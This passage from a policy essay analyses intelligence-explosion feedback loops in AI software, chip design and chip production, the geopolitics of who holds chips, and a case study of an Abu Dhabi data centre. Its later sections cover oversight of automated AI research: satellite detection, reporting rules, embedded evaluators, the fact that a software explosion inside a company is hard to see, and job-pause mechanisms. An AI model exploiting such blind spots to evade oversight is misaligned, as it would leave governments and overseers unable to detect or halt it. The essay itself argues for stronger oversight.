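| 17% of both software and hardware research | 0.17 + 0.85 | 1.02 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.03 | 1.33 |

The combination in the last row led to an explosion within six years in their simulation. In the model, an explosion is a singularity, meaning that growth becomes infinite.

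Software alone exactly meets the threshold because the model uses an r of 1 for software. That is a reasonable middle value, but the result is very sensitive to it. With Forethought's central estimate of 1.2, software alone would exceed the threshold. With an r of 0.5, full automation of software and 5% of everything else would total only 0.83. AI would then need to automate about 8.5% of hardware research, instead of 5%, to reach the threshold.

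### Why software could start the loop and chips could tip it over

Each percentage point of hardware research that AI automates adds five times as much to the total as a point of software research, so automating 10% of hardware research adds as much as automating half of software research. If the condition were all that mattered, an AI company that wanted an explosion should put much of its effort into hardware.

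But the condition measures how strong the feedback is, not when it arrives. Software research is easier to automate, and its improvements return to the workforce sooner. In the table's last row, software gets the total to 1.00 and hardware supplies 0.25 of the remaining 0.33. It would be reasonable to say that this explosion started in software, where AI first did all the research, and just as true to say that it happened because of chips.

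The hardware contribution is probably too large for the first few years. The condition has no term for generation time, and Ord criticises growth models of this kind because improvements in them feed back continuously. Real chips improve one generation at a time. If design and manufacturing took 30 months, six years would allow only two complete generations. If AI cut design to two weeks and manufacturing still took nine months, six years would allow seven. A singularity within six years therefore looks too early if it depends on hardware, and if each generation had a fixed minimum delay, growth would become very fast but never reach a singularity.

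The multiplier of 5 may also be too high. Forethought gets about 3 after allowing for equipment, and at that figure AI would have to automate a third of hardware research to reach the threshold without software automation. Full software automation with 5% automation elsewhere would still exceed the threshold, at 1.23. That result is fairly robust to errors about hardware, but much less so to errors about software.

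A bigger problem for software is the computing power that experiments need. If labour is a third of software research, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, replacing every researcher might contribute about 0.33 rather than 1 on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI automates tasks fast enough, but nobody knows whether AI will automate the hardest tasks that quickly, and running an experiment on scarce chips isn't a task that a better AI can simply take over.

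The comparison between loops also depends on whether more researchers can substitute for smarter ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the standard model implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, chips that only run more copies of a model are worth less than the condition implies, and software or hardware that makes it possible to train a smarter model is worth more.

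### How far each loop could go

A loop that accelerates for only one order of magnitude of improvement would matter much less than one that accelerates for ten. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the room for software improvement by comparing AI with the human brain. It puts a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 operations and assumes that training the first AI at the level of top human experts will take 10^29. Better software could then cut training compute by five orders of magnitude before AI learned as efficiently as people do.

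Forethought adds another four to ten orders because the brain is probably far from the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution had to work within biological limits. This gives a range of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. (The summary of Forethought's main essay says 13, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty.)

The starting point looks questionable. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Jared Kaplan. If training an AI to the level of top experts took only 10^26 operations, the AI would be two orders of magnitude less efficient than a human learner instead of five, and the midpoint would fall to nine. Current models can't do everything that top researchers can, so the training requirement may be higher. But some of the software progress that Forethought expected after human-level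 AI may be happening before it.

The estimate for chips is firmer because it relies on physics. Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. If one operation erases about ten bits, a chip could do at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about six and a half orders of magnitude more than today's roughly 10^13. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed that.

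Energy is the limit on chip production. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, so their share could rise about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply by about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, or a little over five orders of magnitude, before anyone had to build solar panels in space.

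Forethought equates about three orders of magnitude of effective compute with one generation of GPT models, such as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By that measure, software has room for about four more jumps, and better chips for about two. Even the lower estimate for software, nine orders of magnitude, would allow three jumps. Physical limits are therefore unlikely to stop a software explosion early, but diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power could.

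### Three ways takeoff could go

Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, acceleration starts only after robots are building chip factories. Progress is no faster at first than it was from 2020 to 2024, but there is so much room for growth that effective compute eventually doubles in months or less.

In the bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion increases effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows down. Further acceleration would have to wait for better chips, more factories or both. How long that takes would depend on how much very capable AI can do in the physical world. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes it as quite plausible that automated research would soon leave human experts far behind, but much less certain that many such AIs could build radically new physical technology within a couple of years, because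 a shortage of good workers may not be the main obstacle.

The rapid scenario begins with a software explosion of at least six orders of magnitude within months. The more capable AI then shortens the delays in making chips and building factories, so the hardware loops start quickly, before software progress noticeably slows. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Forethought thinks it could conceivably end up doubling every day, about 100 times as fast, though this is reasoning about theoretical limits and not a forecast.

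The three scenarios differ in how abruptly progress speeds up when AI first takes over the work. For software, Forethought cites very speculative estimates that full automation would immediately make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. For chips, it relies on interviews with experts, who thought that an AI chip designer working at 100 times human speed might speed up hardware progress to 2 to 4 times its current rate over a year. A perfect design for a graphics processor, delivered within two years, might make hardware progress 4 to 14 times as fast.

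Chip production would probably have the smallest initial jump. Companies can expand AI computing for a while by using a larger share of existing chips for AI, so growth may already be very fast before robots take over production. When that share approaches 100%, further growth must come from new factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also forecasts that growth will start relatively gradually, while people help build the first advanced robots, and then accelerate until natural resources become scarce.

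Where the loop starts affects both when takeoff happens and how sudden it is. Suppose AI finishes automating software research in January 2029. With an r of 1.39 and a three-month delay, software would be a million times as efficient by about September 2031. If r were 0.7 instead, software would surge and then slow down, and sustained acceleration might have to wait for robots. If robots could run the whole production loop from January 2034, with an r of 1.1 and a first doubling that took two years, they would take until late 2042 to increase chip output 32-fold. AI would finish automating software research on the same date in both cases, but governments would have about eleven more years in the second case to see what was happening.

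Even if we knew that software would come first, we couldn't date the explosion with much confidence. Li and colleagues use one published range for r, from 0.73 to 2.09, to estimate a range of dates. They get a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to the asymptote is 17 months in the version without delays, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The long waits come from values of r just above 1, where progress accelerates so slowly that it would be hard to distinguish from steady growth.

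Feedback from AI to AI research can change the suddenness of takeoff much more than its starting date. *Recursive Criticality* works through an example with two levels of capability, roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it. Without feedback, the first level takes 24 years to reach and the second another 72. With weak feedback, the times fall to about 13 and 12 years. With strong feedback, they fall to 4.5 years and less than six months. The years are only illustrative, since the baseline comes from surveys in which experts expected human-level AI around 2050. But the pattern makes sense, because feedback has had longer to build up by the second level.

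Hardware can lengthen the second period even when software started the process. The weak-feedback version of the example also varies how much computing power is available when AI reaches human level. With eight times as much as that level requires, infrastructure never causes a delay. With only twice as much, the software improvements arrive on schedule, but deploying the most capable AI has to wait until there are enough chips and power.

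## Which countries and companies would host the first loop

Each loop would put different countries and companies in charge. Forethought argues that whoever owns the most AI chips and starts with the best algorithms would control a software explosion. The United States has most of those chips and most of the leading developers, so the explosion would probably happen there, perhaps inside a single company. If progress also depended on better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence through their semiconductor companies. If it depended on building far more chips, mining, construction and energy companies would matter too. That would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, and Forethought thinks authoritarian countries may generally have an advantage.

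Forethought made this argument in March 2025. Later data support it well for software and chip technology. For chip production, the data support it much better for China than for the Gulf.

### Who has the chips

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

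The companies that own the chips often don't develop the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The owners in the last column come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (90% interval) | Main owners of the chips |
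|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72) | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70) | SpaceX |

Together these five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of the world total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies use many of the other chips to choose advertisements, recommend videos or serve cloud customers. During a software explosion, a company like Google could move some of these chips to AI research without building anything.

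China has far fewer chips to move. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

The growth formula that Chan and colleagues use for the software loop shows how much a lead in chips could matter. Suppose two countries have equally good software, but one has 7.2 times as many chips (72% against 10%) and so can run 7.2 times as many automated researchers. If doubling the researchers doubles the pace of progress, the country with fewer chips needs about seven years to make the progress the other makes in one. If researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, it still needs about 2.7 years.

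This calculation assumes that each country pools its chips and that neither learns from the other. American companies compete with each other, so each has only part of the American lead. But Chinese computing power may be even more divided. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American companies at the frontier with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Having dozens of good companies protects China against the failure of any one of them, but it's a disadvantage in a race that favors the largest single stock of chips. A government could order its companies to pool their chips, and the Chinese government might find this easier than the American one would.

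### How far behind the followers are

Countries clearly learn from each other. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, but that Chinese models have followed an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. It also finds that open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026.

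Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary from test to test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged in spring 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular ranking of text models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the lag could grow to nine months.

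Other reports measure the gap by score instead of in months, which makes it seem much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. These figures are compatible with a seven-month lag. If the best model scores 90 on a test and scores rise by 0.4 points a month, a model seven months behind scores about 87, or 3% less.

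For a software explosion, the lag in months is more useful, but the size of the gap it represents depends on the speed of progress. Software efficiency has recently doubled about every 4.5 months, so a seven-month lag means about a threefold difference. If the leader's efficiency were doubling every two weeks, the same lag would mean about 15 doublings, a difference of more than 30,000 times. To stay within a factor of three, followers would have to copy each advance in about three weeks.

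That would be hard if the leader kept its best models for its own research, because followers couldn't then train their own models on those models' answers, a technique called distillation. Ahmed also reports a crackdown on distillation. The lag is measured between released models, so the real lag may already be longer if American companies hold back stronger models than their Chinese rivals do.

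### Chips that cross borders

Followers can also obtain chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It estimates all smuggling through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so China's total is highly uncertain.

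A company can also use chips without importing them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Lennart Heim points out that AI chips, unlike missiles, can be used remotely, for example by a company that builds a data centre in Malaysia. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* warns that remote use also complicates its own map of the world's large AI systems. Chips in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would appear on such a map as Malaysian computing power.

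The American government could also allow more chip exports to China. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a report from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million of them would multiply China's stock by about two and a half. The United States' lead in chips therefore depends partly on export policy, which a later administration could reverse.

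### The suppliers that could stop the chip loop

Making better AI chips depends on companies in several countries. Stanford HAI reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical parts: advanced silicon wafers, the packaging that joins pieces of a chip to its memory, and the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC supplies the wafers and packaging. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the memory. Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and machines, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines.

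Each of these countries could interrupt the chip technology loop, but none could run it alone. Their leverage would also take time to work. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it has, and AI companies could keep using the chips in their data centres. A software explosion that lasted a year might be over before the embargo had much effect. Suppliers could demand more in return the longer progress depended on new generations of chips.

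Huawei lacks full access to these suppliers, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% in 2028 without foreign memory. In that 2028 case, Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable memory and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined difference of about 99 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

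But the gap might not last. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum post from 2025, argues that China could overtake the United States after 2030 if it learns to make its own extreme ultraviolet machines and American data centres run short of power. A war over Taiwan could also change which country leads, though not necessarily in China's favour. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

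### Robots, power and the Gulf

China's advantage is clearest in the industries that a chip production loop would need. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world's total, and American factories installed about 34,000. China also added around 430 gigawatts of power capacity that year, according to the China Electricity Council, while the US Energy Information Administration counted about 49 gigawatts of new large power plants in the United States.

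Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average run well below their maximum output. Even at a fifth of that maximum, one year's additions would supply 86 gigawatts. American data centres used about 31 gigawatts in 2025, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank.

Plenty of power can partly make up for worse chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that gets about 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts. A new site in Abu Dhabi with Nvidia chips should get about 253,000 from 200 megawatts, more than two and a half times as much computing per megawatt. China can supply the extra electricity, but it lacks enough chips. Its robots and power stations would therefore help much more once it could make good chips in large numbers.

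The Gulf states' strengths are energy, money and land. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports plans for 5 gigawatts of data centres in Abu Dhabi and over 6 gigawatts by HUMAIN, a state-backed Saudi company. But the Gulf doesn't make advanced chips, so it will fill these data centres with chips from Taiwan. It also lacks China's robots and network of suppliers. For now it is a place to run AI, which would bring it into a software loop much earlier than Forethought expects but wouldn't give it much control.

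The United States could also lose some of its advantage as a place to build. The Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, reports that American projects move faster than those in most countries, but calls the lead fragile because of permitting, growing political opposition and the limits of the electricity grid. If these slow construction in the United States, American companies have more reason to build in the Gulf.

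### A data centre in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI's Stargate UAE shows how hard it is to say where such a loop would run. OpenAI's partners on the project are the Emirati AI company G42, Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and SoftBank (SiliconANGLE, 2025). As of mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projected that the first two buildings would open in December with 200 megawatts of power and that the site would reach 1,000 megawatts by early 2028.

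| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where do the chips stand? | Abu Dhabi |
| Who owns them? | Probably G42 |
| Who uses them? | OpenAI |
| Whose law applies? | Emirati law on the site, and American export law on the chips |
| Who holds the model's weights? | OpenAI owns them, but a copy must be on the servers whenever the model runs there |
| Where do the researchers sit? | Mostly in San Francisco |

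Suppose OpenAI uses this site for automated research. Someone in San Francisco sets a goal, thousands of copies of a model work on it in Abu Dhabi, and their best idea goes into a training run in Texas. The new model then starts work in Abu Dhabi, so each cycle crosses the border between the US and the UAE twice.

OpenAI could interrupt this loop by stopping the model, the Emirati government by cutting the power or sending in police, and the American government by refusing to license more chips, which it can do at any time before they ship. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes a November 2025 decision that allowed G42 and HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Epoch AI cites reported agreements for 100,000 advanced chips a year.

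OpenAI has the strongest position of the three because it can move the work elsewhere. The first phase would have about 15% of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so losing it would slow the research without stopping it. Losing the full site would be more serious, because its roughly 2 million H100-equivalents would exceed all the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025, though by 2028 OpenAI will probably have much more elsewhere.

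If the UAE seized the site, it would have a very large number of chips but not necessarily a working loop. It would also need people who knew how to run the research and the model's weights, which OpenAI could encrypt or delete with enough warning. After a seizure, the UAE could expect no more American chips. Soliman says that the export arrangement keeps this computing on American infrastructure and under American security protocols, which should make theft harder. Still, the UAE might accept losing future chip deliveries to get the weights of a model far ahead of any other. A company that expected an intelligence explosion would therefore have a good reason to keep its strongest models at home.

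Another country could also attack the site. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states in March 2026 and that the fighting damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later, Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target in a video. Reuters' sources say the UAE now plans a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground, instead of one campus of ten square miles. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the plan.

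Gulf investors may also gain influence over OpenAI by buying a stake in it. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region are discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. An investor with a stake would benefit even from a loop that ran entirely in Texas.

### Would a software lead last?

If the software loop kept accelerating, the leading company might get so far ahead that nobody could check it. Chan and colleagues point out that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. They worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals might attack first to prevent it. Large data centres would be obvious targets, as they have already been in the Gulf.

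The lead would be much less secure if software progress surged and then stalled. If the leader's software became a thousand times as efficient and then stopped improving, a follower that kept improving its own software at today's pace would catch up in about 45 months. The leader would have that long, roughly the time TSMC needed for its first Arizona factory, to turn its better software into an advantage that others couldn't copy.

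It might succeed, since much better AI could design chips, direct construction workers and break into other countries' computers. But it would still need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands for new chips, and perhaps China for robots. Those countries could ask for access to the AI in exchange, though the Netherlands would have little to bargain with if the AI could quickly replace ASML's suppliers. Forethought's claim that power would spread more widely in the later loops therefore depends on how good the AI becomes before those loops start.

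### What outsiders could see

The fastest loop is also the hardest to see, because a software explosion could run inside a company without new chips or buildings. Chan and colleagues write that current reporting rules either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what they must measure.

Large data centres are easier to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how researchers use satellite images and information about chips to estimate a site's computing power. Cooling equipment is especially useful because the amount of cooling gives a good idea of how much power the chips use. In pictures of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI identified rows of chillers with 24 fans each.

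The pictures don't show what the chips are doing, though. A data centre running automated researchers looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions, and it may also be unclear who owns and uses the chips. Epoch AI's public map also includes only a minority of the world's AI computing power. Its latest detailed image of the Abu Dhabi site was a year old in November 2026, so Epoch estimated the opening date partly from the progress of a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

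A chip production loop would be very hard to hide. Building the chip factories and power stations would take years, and orders for lithography machines would rise long before the chips arrived. A chip technology loop could be partly hidden. A company can design a chip in private, but it has to send the design to a factory, usually in another country, and order enough wafers to make a difference.

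### Reporting rules and resident evaluators

Since governments would have the least warning of a software explosion, Chan and colleagues want companies to report standard measurements to governments and outside auditors. These would include how much of the research AI does, how quickly algorithms are improving, and how the company divides its research spending between people, experiments and automated researchers. Economists need this spending breakdown to estimate r. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report incidents with internal AI systems and how they decide to use those systems more widely.

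Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could go further and require independent evaluators to test models before companies use them internally, or place evaluators inside the companies. They compare this to how American regulators oversee nuclear power plants and banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do something similar voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These evaluators can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

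These evaluators can learn what satellites can't show, such as whether AI chose the experiments or only wrote the code. But each works within limits that a company agreed to. A company that wanted to hide an intelligence explosion could decline to invite them, and a voluntary arrangement with a company in San Francisco provides no information about a laboratory in Beijing.

Chan and colleagues also propose more oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, including ways to pause particular jobs. In Abu Dhabi, an Emirati inspector could measure a data centre's power use and count its chips, but would need OpenAI's help to identify the research jobs. An evaluator at OpenAI could identify them but would have no authority to stop them. A reliable pause might need both governments, because American law could apply to OpenAI wherever its servers are, and Emirati law could apply to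 the data centre whoever was using it.

Stopping the jobs might be easier than deciding who may order it. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with badly designed powers could slow every company except the one it favoured, which would create the concentration of power that the oversight was meant to prevent.
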